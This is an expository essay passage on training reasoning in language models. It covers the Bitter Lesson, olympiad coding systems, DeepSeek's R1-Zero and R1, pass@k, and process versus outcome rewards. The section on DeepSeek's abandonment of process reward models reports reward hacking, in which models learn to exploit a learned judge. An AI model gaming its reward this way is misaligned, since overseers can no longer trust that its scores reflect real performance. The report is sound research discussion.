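GenCluster also improves with more computation, as a general method should. Its score rose from 332.27 with 50 programs per subtask to 446.75 with 5,000. However, it uses a lot of computation. Writing the programs took about 7.3 billion tokens, and the tournament took about the same number.

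#### Letting the model choose more of the work

Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, replaced much of this with a feedback loop called GenCorrect. GenCorrect gives the model the whole problem and lets it choose which subtasks to work on, whereas its predecessors split every problem into subtasks in advance. Letting the model choose greatly reduces the number of programs it needs to generate.

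GenCorrect has five rounds. In each round, the model writes up to 200 programs, and the system picks ten that differ from one another and submits them. The olympiad's evaluator returns a score for every subtask. The next round's prompt contains the best scores so far and three earlier programs. The system selects these three so as to preserve solved subtasks, address remaining gaps and keep some variety. The five rounds use all 50 submissions the olympiad allows.

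The researchers tested two models. Nano-CC has 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for any one token, and Ultra-CC has 550 billion, of which 55 billion are active.

| Scores on the 2025 olympiad | Nano-CC | Ultra-CC |
|---|---|---|
| Average for one program per problem | 291 | 304 |
| After one round of GenCorrect | 360.6 | 343.9 |
| After five rounds of GenCorrect | 468.2 | 502.0 |
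| Best of 200 programs, without a submission limit | 461 | 505 |

The gain from 291 to 468 points overstates the value of the design, because it also includes the benefit of submitting 50 programs instead of one. In the last row, which is a better comparison, writing 200 programs and keeping the best score on each subtask gave nearly the same result, but the olympiad does not allow 200 submissions. GenCorrect's advantage is that it reached this level within the submission limit, although it could write up to 1,000 programs per problem to do so.

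Ultra-CC was behind Nano-CC after the first round but gained 158 points over the next four, compared with 108 for Nano-CC. This complicates the claim that human designs do not improve as computing power grows. The loop stayed the same, but the stronger model made better use of its feedback. So a design can become more useful as models improve if it gives them information and lets them choose the solution.

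In August 2026, Ficek and colleagues ran a competition version of Ultra-CC on the new olympiad problems during the contest. It scored 535.4 points, above the best human score of 498.27. The run was unofficial and unsupervised. It followed the contestants' time and submission limits but used up to 760 graphics processors.

For that run, the researchers expanded the last round to 1,000 programs and added test generators and a scoring script to choose among them. They later ran the ordinary five-round version five times. Its scores averaged 521.72 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. The competition score falls inside that range, so one run is not enough to show that these additions helped.

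### How long is the long run?

A critic can accept that general methods win eventually and still find the Bitter Lesson's timescale too vague. The scientist Michael Nielsen objects that its "ultimately" could mean five, 20 or 100 years, which gives developers little guidance about what to do now.

Nielsen also disputes the chess example, because he sees Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, as a hybrid of computation and human knowledge. It searched about 200 million positions per second at its peak, but it judged them with roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from chess expertise. One feature concerned a rook behind a pawn that might soon capture an enemy pawn, and Deep Blue's designers considered it critically important in the second game of the match. Experts derived many of the features by studying games that earlier versions had lost.

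AlphaZero, a later program from Google DeepMind, learned chess from the rules and self-play, without such features, which fits Sutton's prediction. But Nielsen guesses, admittedly without evidence, that the same approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. If so, the hybrid was the right choice for about two decades.

Sutton's essay is about periods slightly longer than a typical research project, so its advice is aimed more at people choosing a research direction than at those trying to win an upcoming contest. OpenAI's team was arguably right to build a strategy for o1-ioi, because it had a contest to enter, and then to test whether o3 still needed one.

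How well the lesson applies also depends on the kind of human knowledge involved. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who says that some problems in physics are almost hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become manageable when researchers build in the relevant symmetries. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind adds that the lesson applies more where human knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically.

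By that standard, a developer's theory of how to think through a difficult problem is a poor thing to build in, because nobody can state it precisely or prove it correct. The rule that a program must pass its public tests is much safer to build in, because it is exact and remains true however capable the model becomes. The Codeforces results fit this distinction, since filtering by public tests gave most of the strategy's benefit.

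### Human text as a starting point

Another objection is that free reasoning is already full of human knowledge. Base models learn from text that people wrote, and they use self-checking phrases such as "wait" before any reinforcement learning. The model therefore starts with largely human reasoning habits, although an outcome reward leaves it free to change them.

Sutton takes this objection further than most. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether language models are an example of the Bitter Lesson. Sutton answered that they use massive computation but also build in a great deal of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, as other methods overtook hand-built chess programs in the history he described.

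Earlier in the interview, Patel had suggested that imitating people gives a model reasonable ways to approach a problem, so that it gets some answers right and reinforcement learning can build on those. Sutton rejected this, arguing that knowledge has to be about something that can turn out true or false, and that a model that only imitates text has no goal that would make one response right and another wrong.

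His objection is stronger against pretraining alone than against reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check does define a right answer. When Patel raised olympiad mathematics, Sutton accepted that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but he considered this closer to planning and different from learning how the physical world behaves.

The experiments described earlier support Patel on the narrower question of how to start. In Hanna and Corrado's gridworld, agents without pretraining did not learn the task at all. Ficek and colleagues found a milder version of this effect with Nano-CC. Thirty steps of reinforcement learning on the original Nemotron model raised its score on the 2025 olympiad from 21.7% to 24.9% of the points. Training the original model to imitate solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, raised the score to 46.7%, and 30 steps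 of reinforcement learning after that raised it to 48.7%. But 30 steps is a short run, and the Bitter Lesson is about what happens with much more computation.

Sutton conceded in the interview that starting with human knowledge does not have to be bad, but claimed that in practice it always has been. He speculated that people get locked into the human-knowledge approach and are then overtaken by more scalable methods. He also called the lesson "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and said that it need not hold for the next 70 years. If so, developers have reason to be suspicious of their own designs, but they cannot use the lesson to determine whether a particular design will fail.

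#### Thinking without human language

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) are more favorable to reasoning models. They point out that a language model can in principle run any algorithm by writing out intermediate results, and they cite DeepSeek's work as a success for learning from self-generated data.

They object that developers have mostly trained models to reason as people do, by prompting for human-like chains of thought, imitating records of human thinking, or rewarding steps that match human examples. They think human language is highly unlikely to be the best medium for computation, and they expect a system that learns from experience to find better ones, perhaps using symbols or continuous quantities. On this view, requiring a model to reason in words still builds in a large human design choice, even if its reasoning is otherwise unconstrained.

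Silver and Sutton also argue that a model may inherit mistaken ways of thinking. A model trained on human thoughts and expert answers from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on those from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each explanation by making predictions and running experiments. A reward for matching the accepted answer would not have led a model to do the same, even if its chain of thought had been completely free. They therefore want rewards that come from the consequences of an agent's actions, such as the measured strength of a new material.

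Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves theorems in a formal language and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with around 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more through reinforcement learning. It learned to prove theorems in ways quite unlike those of human mathematicians. AlphaProof is therefore good evidence that learning can go far beyond human examples, but weaker evidence that developers should do without them.

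### Comparing the two approaches as computation grows

The Bitter Lesson is a claim about how fast two approaches improve, so comparing them at a single budget cannot test it. Suppose that designed reasoning starts with a score of $D$ and gains $d$ points each time the computing budget doubles, while free reasoning starts with a lower score, $F$, but gains a larger number of points, $f$. Free reasoning catches up after $n$ doublings, where

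$$n = \frac{D - F}{f - d}$$

If the designed version starts at 40 and gains 3 points each time the budget doubles, and the free version starts at 25 and gains 5, their scores are equal after 7.5 doublings, at about 180 times the original budget. That takes just under four years if a developer's budget doubles every six months, and 15 years if it doubles every two years. Developers who see only the first few doublings would conclude that the designed version is better, and they would be right for their purposes. Real scores do not follow straight lines forever, so the date would be hard to predict even from good measurements.

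A direct test would train copies of one base model on the same problems with several amounts of compute, for example 1, 4, 16 and 64 times the smallest amount. One set of copies would receive only outcome rewards, and another would follow a designed way of reasoning. If the outcome-only copies improved more with each increase in compute, the result would support the claim that learning uses computation better than designed reasoning does. The researchers would have to count all the tokens each approach uses, including those used for judges and discarded attempts.

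A third set of copies should start training with the design and finish without it. If they ended up performing as well as the copies that never had it, the design would have done no lasting harm, and developers could safely use one as a temporary aid. If they still performed worse, that would be evidence for the claim that designs hinder learning.

The olympiad studies provide only part of this. Samadi and colleagues found that a designed search gained about 17 points on average with each doubling of attempts, but they did not vary the model's training. El-Kishky and colleagues compared two models with different amounts of training, but the procedure around the models also changed. The computing required is a serious obstacle to doing better. Ficek and colleagues left reinforcement learning out of Ultra-CC because a single run exceeded their computing budget, and a full test with a model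 of that size would need at least a dozen runs.

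## Do human examples of reasoning help or hold the model back?

The Bitter Lesson suggests that a model will eventually reason best if nobody shows it how. But a model that never solves a problem learns nothing from an outcome reward, and worked examples may be what gets it started. DeepSeek tried both approaches on the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base (671 billion parameters, 37 billion active per token). DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight into reinforcement learning, while DeepSeek-R1 was first fine-tuned on worked examples, a step called a cold start.

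### R1-Zero, trained without examples

DeepSeek's researchers suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model explored. One reason, given in the January 2026 revision of *DeepSeek-R1*, is that people who write out solutions often omit the reflection and checking that led to them, so a model that imitates those solutions has little chance to learn these habits.

R1-Zero's prompt called for reasoning first and then an answer, each inside its own pair of tags. The model received one reward for a correct answer, checked with fixed rules, and another of equal weight for using the tags. Training lasted 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions.

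R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised it to 86.7%. On the MATH benchmark, which sorts problems into five levels of difficulty, accuracy improved most on the hardest level, from about 55% to 90%. Accuracy on the three easiest levels soon reached 90% to 95%.

R1-Zero's reasoning also changed during training. Three experts listed ten words that suggest reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check". By the end of training, the number of these words in R1-Zero's responses was five to seven times as high as at the start. But the responses also grew much longer, so reflection per line may have increased less. The list also includes "but" and "however", which appear in all kinds of writing. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step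 8,000. The researchers call this an "aha moment", but they also raised the token limit at step 8,200, which may explain part of the jump.

R1-Zero could have learned some of its habits from OpenAI answers in its pretraining data. To rule this out, the researchers ran similar training on Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's o1. Trained without any examples, the model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME and 18.1% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for Qwen's instruction-tuned version. So a model can improve through this kind of training without earlier exposure to a reasoning model's output.

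Reinforcement learning does seem to need a good base model, though. Early in the project, it failed on two smaller models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters, which tended to repeat themselves as their responses got longer. The researchers attribute the failures to the models' size. But it worked on Qwen2-Math-7B, which is as small as one of the models that failed, so that model's mathematical pretraining probably mattered as well.

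### Whose reasoning did R1 imitate?

Most of the reasoning in the few thousand examples used for R1's cold start came from R1-Zero. R1-Zero made several attempts at each of several thousand problems, and the researchers kept the correct, readable ones. Human annotators rewrote some of this reasoning in a more conversational style. A language model then rewrote more of it, using the annotators' versions as a guide, and people checked the results.

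The main motive for giving R1's reasoning a human style was to make a better product. Users find reasoning more engaging when it reads like a person thinking aloud, with "I" in place of R1-Zero's usual "we". The researchers acknowledge that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential beyond human ideas about reasoning. Comparing R1-Zero with R1 therefore shows, at best, the effect of putting a machine's reasoning into a human style, not the effect of learning from solutions that people wrote.

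R1's training had four stages, and the researchers tested the model after each one:

1. Dev1 is the base model after supervised fine-tuning on the cold-start examples.
2. Dev2 is Dev1 after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems.
3. Dev3 is the original base model again, fine-tuned on about 800,000 new examples. About 600,000 of these contain reasoning sampled from the model that the first round of reinforcement learning produced. The rest cover tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions.
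4. R1 is Dev3 after another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning, which also covered general requests.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
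| Codeforces rating (programming) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |

R1 scored much higher than R1-Zero in programming and in following instructions. It scored 1.9 points higher on the AIME, or about half a problem out of 30. But R1-Zero scored 9.3 points higher on the Chinese olympiad and 4.3 points higher on the science questions.

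Dev1 was a base model trained on a few thousand examples, without reinforcement learning. It scored 59.0% in mathematics, while the base model scored 15.6% at the start of R1-Zero's training, so the examples came with a gain of more than 43 points. The researchers describe Dev1's lower score than R1-Zero's 77.9% as a partial degradation and blame the small number of examples, but Dev1 did not start with R1-Zero's abilities. The gain was possible partly because R1-Zero's long search had already produced the examples.

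The final scores don't isolate the effect of the examples either, because several other things changed between R1-Zero and R1:

- R1-Zero's run took about 101,000 GPU hours, while R1's took about 41,000.
- R1-Zero had a higher token limit late in training than R1 had in its first round of reinforcement learning.
- R1 had an additional reward for keeping to one language.
- R1 learned from a wider range of data, including software engineering tasks and human preferences.
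- Dev3 started again from the base model, so Dev2 influenced R1 only through the examples it supplied.

R1-Zero's lead in olympiad mathematics could come from more training or more room to reason, and R1's lead in programming could come from additional data. To isolate the effect of the examples, researchers would need to give the same reinforcement learning to four copies of the base model: one with no examples, one with R1-Zero's raw reasoning, one with a rewritten version of that reasoning, and one with solutions that people wrote.

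A comparison on a smaller model is somewhat cleaner. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps. They trained another only by distillation, in which a model learns from the output of a stronger one, by having it imitate the 800,000 examples.

| Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
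| Reinforcement learning alone | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation alone | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

Imitation performed much better, but the examples came from a model about 20 times larger that had been trained with reinforcement learning. The result is useful to developers who have access to a better model, but it offers little guidance to those training the best one, because they have no better model to imitate. DeepSeek's researchers conclude that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

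### Habits that make learning possible

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied which of a model's initial reasoning habits matter for reinforcement learning. They trained two base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, for the same 250 steps on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

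The researchers looked for four behaviors in the models' reasoning:

- verification, or checking an intermediate result
- backtracking, or dropping an approach that isn't working
- subgoal setting, or breaking the problem into smaller parts
- backward chaining, or working back from the target

Before training, Qwen showed all four behaviors more often than Llama. Qwen's scores rose as it began to verify and backtrack more, while Llama hardly ever did either. Because the two models differ in many other ways, Gandhi and colleagues then changed Llama's habits directly. They fine-tuned it on Countdown solutions that they had asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write using particular behaviors, then repeated the reinforcement learning. In a separate experiment, they continued Llama's pretraining on mathematical web pages that were either rich in the four behaviors or nearly free of them.

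| What Llama learned from first | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | About 30% |
| Empty reasoning, or filler as long as real reasoning | About 30% to 35% |
| Solutions with all four behaviors | Matched or exceeded Qwen |
| The same behaviors, but only wrong solutions | As good as with correct solutions |
| Web pages rich in the behaviors | Matched Qwen |
| Web pages with few of the behaviors | Limited improvement |

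The result with wrong solutions is the most surprising. The examples evidently helped by giving Llama a way of searching, not by teaching it the answers, and the reward then separated good searches from bad ones. The web-page experiment is well controlled, because another model rewrote both sets of pages in the same format, with 8.3 million tokens in each.

These findings support DeepSeek's criticism of human solutions. A textbook proof with no false starts would teach a model little about backtracking. The researchers examined 200,000 documents from two mathematical collections and found that backtracking and verification were rare even there.

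After Llama had learned all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking but weakened the other two. Qwen at first wrote comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high", but later it tried one combination after another until it found the answer. So a model can drop a human-looking way of reasoning that it no longer needs. Examples can also do damage, as when Qwen stopped exploring the useful behaviors it had started with after being fine-tuned on empty reasoning.

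All of this evidence comes from small models and a game that suits trial and error. Gandhi and colleagues expect the principle to hold elsewhere but think programming or creative writing may depend on different behaviors.

### New abilities, or more reliable old ones?

How much the starting point matters depends on what reinforcement learning can add. If it only makes existing abilities more reliable, the base model and its examples set a limit on everything that follows. Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

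$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first in 30% of its attempts and the second in 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first in 95% of attempts and never solves the second.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 48% |
| 8 | 55% | 50% |
| 64 | 86% | 50% |
| 256 | nearly 100% | 50% |

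The trained model's success rate with one attempt is three times as high, but it can no longer solve half of the test. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found this kind of crossover in several model families, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better when $k$ was small, but the base models overtook them as $k$ grew. The paper also reports that the base models could already produce the trained models' reasoning paths, and concludes that the trained models' abilities are "bounded by the base model".

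A smaller experiment in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) suggests the same. The base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got 29 school maths problems wrong when it always chose its most likely next token, but solved them after reinforcement learning. When the researchers sampled 64 attempts from the base model, it also solved all 29. These problems were easy, though, and the base model solved them in about 24% of single attempts. The paper also found that longer training modestly improved reasoning, in addition to a larger gain from better formatting.

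#### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object that pass@k gives base models credit for lucky guesses. The problem is serious on the AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A set of 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer to a given problem 64% of the time.

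They therefore counted an attempt as a success only if its reasoning was also correct. Another language model judged each attempt's reasoning several times, and the researchers inspected by hand the cases where the two measures disagreed most. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with reinforcement learning on 17,000 mathematics problems. The base model caught up as usual on ordinary pass@k, but on the stricter measure the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was larger on the 2025 problems, which came out after the base model's training data ended.

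The trained model had no such lead on easier benchmarks, which the base model could solve with enough attempts, or on a benchmark with many physics problems. The stricter measure also depends on the judge, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model that could be more lenient toward reasoning in a style like its own.

Programming avoids both problems, because a lucky guess rarely passes a set of tests and no judge has to read the reasoning. Wen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning also improved pass@k on most versions of LiveCodeBench, even with many attempts. However, the model they tested had learned from R1's examples before reinforcement learning began. The result is therefore evidence that learning from examples and reinforcement learning work well together, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning can do without examples.

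#### When sharper steps become a new skill

The two sides may also disagree less than they appear to. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by improving small steps the model can already do. Suppose a problem takes 40 steps and the base model gets each one right 70% of the time. It will solve the problem about once in 1.6 million attempts, too rarely for any experiment to detect. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 95%, the model succeeds about 13% of the time, so it can now solve a problem it almost never solved before, using only steps it could already do.

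In the proof by Ran-Milo and colleagues, the model almost never earns a reward on long problems, so the training has to include shorter ones that use the same steps.

A 2026 review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describes a similar compromise as the current consensus. Reinforcement learning makes the model more reliable on problems the base model already solves, and may produce new behavior on problems near the limit of its ability. The choice of training problems therefore matters as much as the choice of examples.

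### Does a cold start widen or narrow the search?

A cold start could widen the range of solutions a model tries or narrow it to those in the examples. Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026) measured this range in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* by sampling 256 attempts per problem, grouping those with similar wording, and counting the distinct groups of correct and incorrect attempts. The table gives the averages for models with 1.5 billion parameters. Distillation here means learning from R1's reasoning.

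| Training | AIME 2024, correct | AIME 2024, incorrect | AIME 2025, correct | AIME 2025, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.4 | 88.2 | 4.4 | 97.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.3 | 46.1 | 2.3 | 41.1 |
| Distillation | 22.2 | 82.2 | 14.4 | 67.2 |
| Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 22.5 | 22.6 | 7.0 | 16.5 |

Distillation greatly increased the variety of correct solutions, while reinforcement learning mainly removed incorrect ones. Reinforcement learning usually removed some correct ones too, which would explain why base models overtake trained models when $k$, the number of attempts per problem, is large. Matsutani and colleagues think this is why training on examples first and then using reinforcement learning works well.

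A model that is right more often has more correct attempts to sort into groups, so part of the increase in correct groups after distillation is automatic. The drop after reinforcement learning is more convincing, because it happened even though accuracy went up. Attempts worded differently don't always use different methods, and the distilled models' long responses leave more room for the wording to vary. Several developers made these models with different data, so the training method isn't the only difference between the rows.

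Even so, the results are evidence against the simplest version of DeepSeek's worry, that examples necessarily narrow a model's exploration. Examples of long, varied reasoning seem to widen it. They also make rewards less scarce, so there are fewer questions on which every attempt fails and the model learns nothing.

The evidence that human examples permanently limit a model is weaker but not negligible. R1 never matched R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad, and the rewriting may have hurt its performance, although the differences in training could also explain the gap. Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate on whatever already works, so a model that starts with one narrow style may not learn others. This risk is greatest when the examples are short, polished solutions, which are what people most often write down.

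A small model, or one that lacks habits such as backtracking, therefore has much to gain from cold-start examples, which should include mistakes and corrections. A large model with a strong mathematical base can do without them, as R1-Zero did. DeepSeek's work also suggests a way to combine the two approaches. Its researchers first let one model search without examples, then used what it found to teach others. The search took a lot of compute, but the smaller models that learned from the results did not have to repeat it.

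## Should each step of the reasoning be rewarded?

Worked examples shape a model's reasoning before reinforcement learning begins, while process rewards shape it throughout training by scoring individual steps. These scores could assign credit more precisely than an outcome reward does, but it is difficult to make them accurate, affordable and hard for the model to exploit.

### How to score a step

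A process reward model is a network that reads a question and part of a solution, then scores the latest step. To get scored steps for training it, developers can pay people to mark each step as right or wrong. They can also estimate a step's value by having a model finish the solution several times from that step and counting how many of the continuations reach the right answer.

Suppose that an attempt has five steps and ends in a wrong answer, and that a developer samples ten continuations at each point.

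| Point in the attempt | Success rate from here | Change due to the step | Sum of this and later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 6 of 10 | | |
| After step 1 | 7 of 10 | +0.1 | −0.6 |
| After step 2 | 8 of 10 | +0.1 | −0.7 |
| After step 3 | 2 of 10 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| After step 4 | 1 of 10 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| After step 5 (wrong answer) | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The success rate falls from 8 in 10 to 2 in 10 at step 3, so that step receives most of the penalty. An outcome reward would penalize every token equally, including those in the two good steps. If 60% of the attempts in a GRPO group were correct, each token in this incorrect attempt would get −0.6 before dividing by the standard deviation.

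Training can use these changes in two ways. If each step's advantage is its own change, steps 1 and 2 get positive advantages and step 3 gets a negative one. If it is the sum of the step's own change and all later ones, as in the version of GRPO from *DeepSeekMath*, even the good steps get negative advantages because a bad one follows them. When the continuations come from the model in training, both methods are right on average, but the second is noisier because a step's advantage also depends on the steps after it.

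The success rates are noisy too. With ten continuations, chance alone typically moves each rate by about 0.13. The drop at step 3 is too big to be luck, but the gains at steps 1 and 2 could easily be luck. Detecting a gain of 0.1 with reasonable confidence would take about 150 continuations at each point.

*AutoPSV* (2024) describes a method that needs less computation. It trains a verifier only on whole solutions and whether they ended correctly. In theory, a well-trained verifier's score for an unfinished solution estimates the chance that it will end correctly, so one score replaces the ten continuations. The method then labels the first step at which the score drops by more than a set proportion as the first error. In the example, the relative drop at step 3 would be 75%. The risk is that the verifier's mistakes produce wrong labels.

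A success rate depends on what the model can do with a step as well as on whether the step is correct. A correct but unfamiliar idea may lower the rate because the model can't build on it. A wrong step may leave the rate unchanged if the model usually corrects the mistake later.

### Why the change matters more than the success rate

Rewarding each step with the success rate that follows it can favor a failed attempt over a successful one. Suppose the success rate on a question starts at 0.5. One attempt reaches 0.9 after its first step, stays there after its second and then gives a wrong answer, worth 0. Another drops to 0.3, stays there and then gives the right answer, worth 1. The success rates add up to 1.8 for the failed attempt and 1.6 for the successful one. If each step is instead rewarded with the change in success rate, the totals are −0.5 and +0.5, so the successful attempt scores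 higher.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove this point in general in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, even for the case where a different model writes the continuations, provided that the estimates are accurate. On average, the changes along an attempt add up to the success rate of the model in training minus that of the model that writes the continuations. The second rate is fixed, so the model in training can increase the total only by succeeding more often.

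Jia and colleagues also construct a case in which training on raw success rates falls short of the best possible result by at least a third of the reward scale. They point out that researchers have used both methods with language models. *Math-Shepherd* (2024), for example, uses raw success rates, while Setlur and colleagues (2024) use changes in the success rate.

### Choosing answers and training models

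The early evidence for step labels came from mathematics. Uesato and colleagues (2022) compared feedback on steps with feedback on outcomes for math word problems. Lightman and colleagues (2023) then reported that step labels could work better than outcome labels on harder problems.

Lightman and colleagues used their labels to train a verifier. A model wrote candidate solutions, people marked each step, and the verifier learned to predict their marks, which then helped to pick the best candidate. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), this improved performance by about 8% over verifiers trained on final answers. The same source estimates that the gain was worth about as much as eight times more training compute, while fine-tuning used only about 0.001% of the compute for pretraining. (That figure leaves out the work of the people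 who marked the steps.)

This is good evidence for using step scores to choose among answers, but much weaker evidence for using them as rewards. Choosing among answers doesn't change the model that writes them, but when the scores become rewards, every update pushes the model toward whatever the verifier scores highly, including steps it scores highly by mistake.

DeepSeek's researchers tried process reward models early in their work on R1 and gave them up. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons:

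1. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
2. It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and labelling by hand does not scale.
3. The model learns to exploit a learned judge, a problem known as reward hacking. Retraining the judge to keep up takes more compute and complicates the training.

They found that process reward models were good at reranking a model's answers and guiding a search, but concluded that the benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning was small compared with the extra computation. Their account gives no scores, so readers can't tell how small the benefit was. They also caution that their failure doesn't show that the approach can't work.

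The third reason, reward hacking, applies to all learned judges. DeepSeek's researchers avoided using them for reasoning tasks, even to score only the final answer. For general requests they had no alternative, so they used reward models trained on preferences. They limited these to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round of training because they had found that longer training with them could lead to reward hacking.

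The researchers' failure with Monte Carlo tree search also supports the second reason. In this method, a model builds its answer in parts and a value model predicts which partial answers are worth extending. The researchers had trouble training a value model that was accurate enough to do this. A value model and the success rate of continuations both estimate how likely a partial answer is to lead to a correct final answer, so judging a partial answer seems to be difficult even when nobody has to say whether a particular step is correct.

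Fresh continuations avoid much of this. A developer can cut the text at any point, generate new continuations from there, and check their final answers automatically. This leaves no learned judge for the model to exploit, but it requires generating a great deal of extra text.

### Are outcomes harder to learn from?

Jia and colleagues show that learning from outcome rewards can take surprisingly little extra data compared with learning from step rewards, even though an outcome reward carries less information than a full set of step rewards. They study offline learning, in which the learner has a fixed set of recorded attempts. Each step has a true reward. The learner sees every step's reward in process data, but only their total in outcome data.

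The usual worry about outcome data is coverage, meaning how well the recorded attempts represent the behavior being evaluated. Suppose the recorded attempts take one of two options at random at each of 20 steps, while the best policy always takes the first. The best policy makes each choice only twice as often as the recorded attempts do, but it produces its complete sequence $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as often. If outcome data required coverage of complete sequences, learning from it would take an impractical number of attempts.

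It doesn't, under their assumptions. They fit a reward to each step so that the rewards add up to the recorded totals, and then use those fitted rewards as if they were real. The error in evaluating a policy is at most on the order of

$$H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $C$ is the coverage ratio for single choices (2 in the example), $n$ is the number of attempts, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions under consideration and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. The data needed therefore grows with $H^3$, which is 8,000 for 20 steps, and not with $2^H$.

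When many attempts pass through the same intermediate state, errors in a fitted reward show up in the totals. The reward might overrate the first half of one attempt and underrate the second half by the same amount, which leaves that total correct. But each first half also occurs with many different second halves, and the errors can cancel in all of these combinations only if they hardly vary from one first half to another or from one second half to another.

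A later analysis, *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), reports that learning offline from outcome rewards instead of step rewards increases the minimum amount of data needed by exactly one factor of $H$, the number of steps. For a 100-step task, that would mean roughly 100 times as much data.

#### Why the theory fits language models poorly

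The argument depends on different attempts reaching the same state. In a language model, the state is all the text so far, so once two attempts differ by a word, they can never reach the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of single choices then becomes essentially the same as coverage of whole attempts, which removes the advantage. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) makes a similar point about multi-stage processes, where coverage gets exponentially worse as the number of stages grows.

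The rewards also differ. In the theory, the outcome is the sum of the step rewards, so it already includes partial credit. In a mathematics problem with a right-or-wrong check, the only true reward comes at the end. Process data in the theory's sense would then be a row of zeros followed by the outcome, which adds no information to the outcome alone. Human labels add a person's judgment of which steps are correct, a kind of information the theory does not cover.

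Reinforcement learning for language models is also mostly online, meaning the model collects new attempts as it learns. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, give an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes when good coverage is possible. But they also describe a family of two-step problems in which learning from outcomes alone takes exponentially more attempts than learning from step rewards. The reward in these problems depends on $d$ hidden numbers. Doubling $d$ roughly quadruples the number of attempts needed with step rewards, but squares the number needed with outcomes alone.

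Chen and colleagues warn about the common practice of fitting a reward model first and then exploring with it. A wrong reward model can keep the learner away from the data that would correct the model. In the worst case, no amount of data is enough. Their algorithm avoids this by updating its estimates of the rewards and of future success together.

The theory therefore doesn't settle whether each step of written reasoning should be rewarded. It is more informative about tasks in which different attempts can reach the same state, as when different sequences of moves in Sokoban lead to the same board.

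### Outcome rewards already favor sound reasoning

Step rewards would be less necessary if an outcome reward already improved the steps. Wen and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning on answers produced more correct reasoning on the AIME, offer an explanation. They assume that an attempt with correct reasoning is more likely to end in a correct answer than one with incorrect reasoning. Call these two chances $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and let $p$ be the share of attempts with correct reasoning. In a large group of attempts, the average GRPO advantages are then

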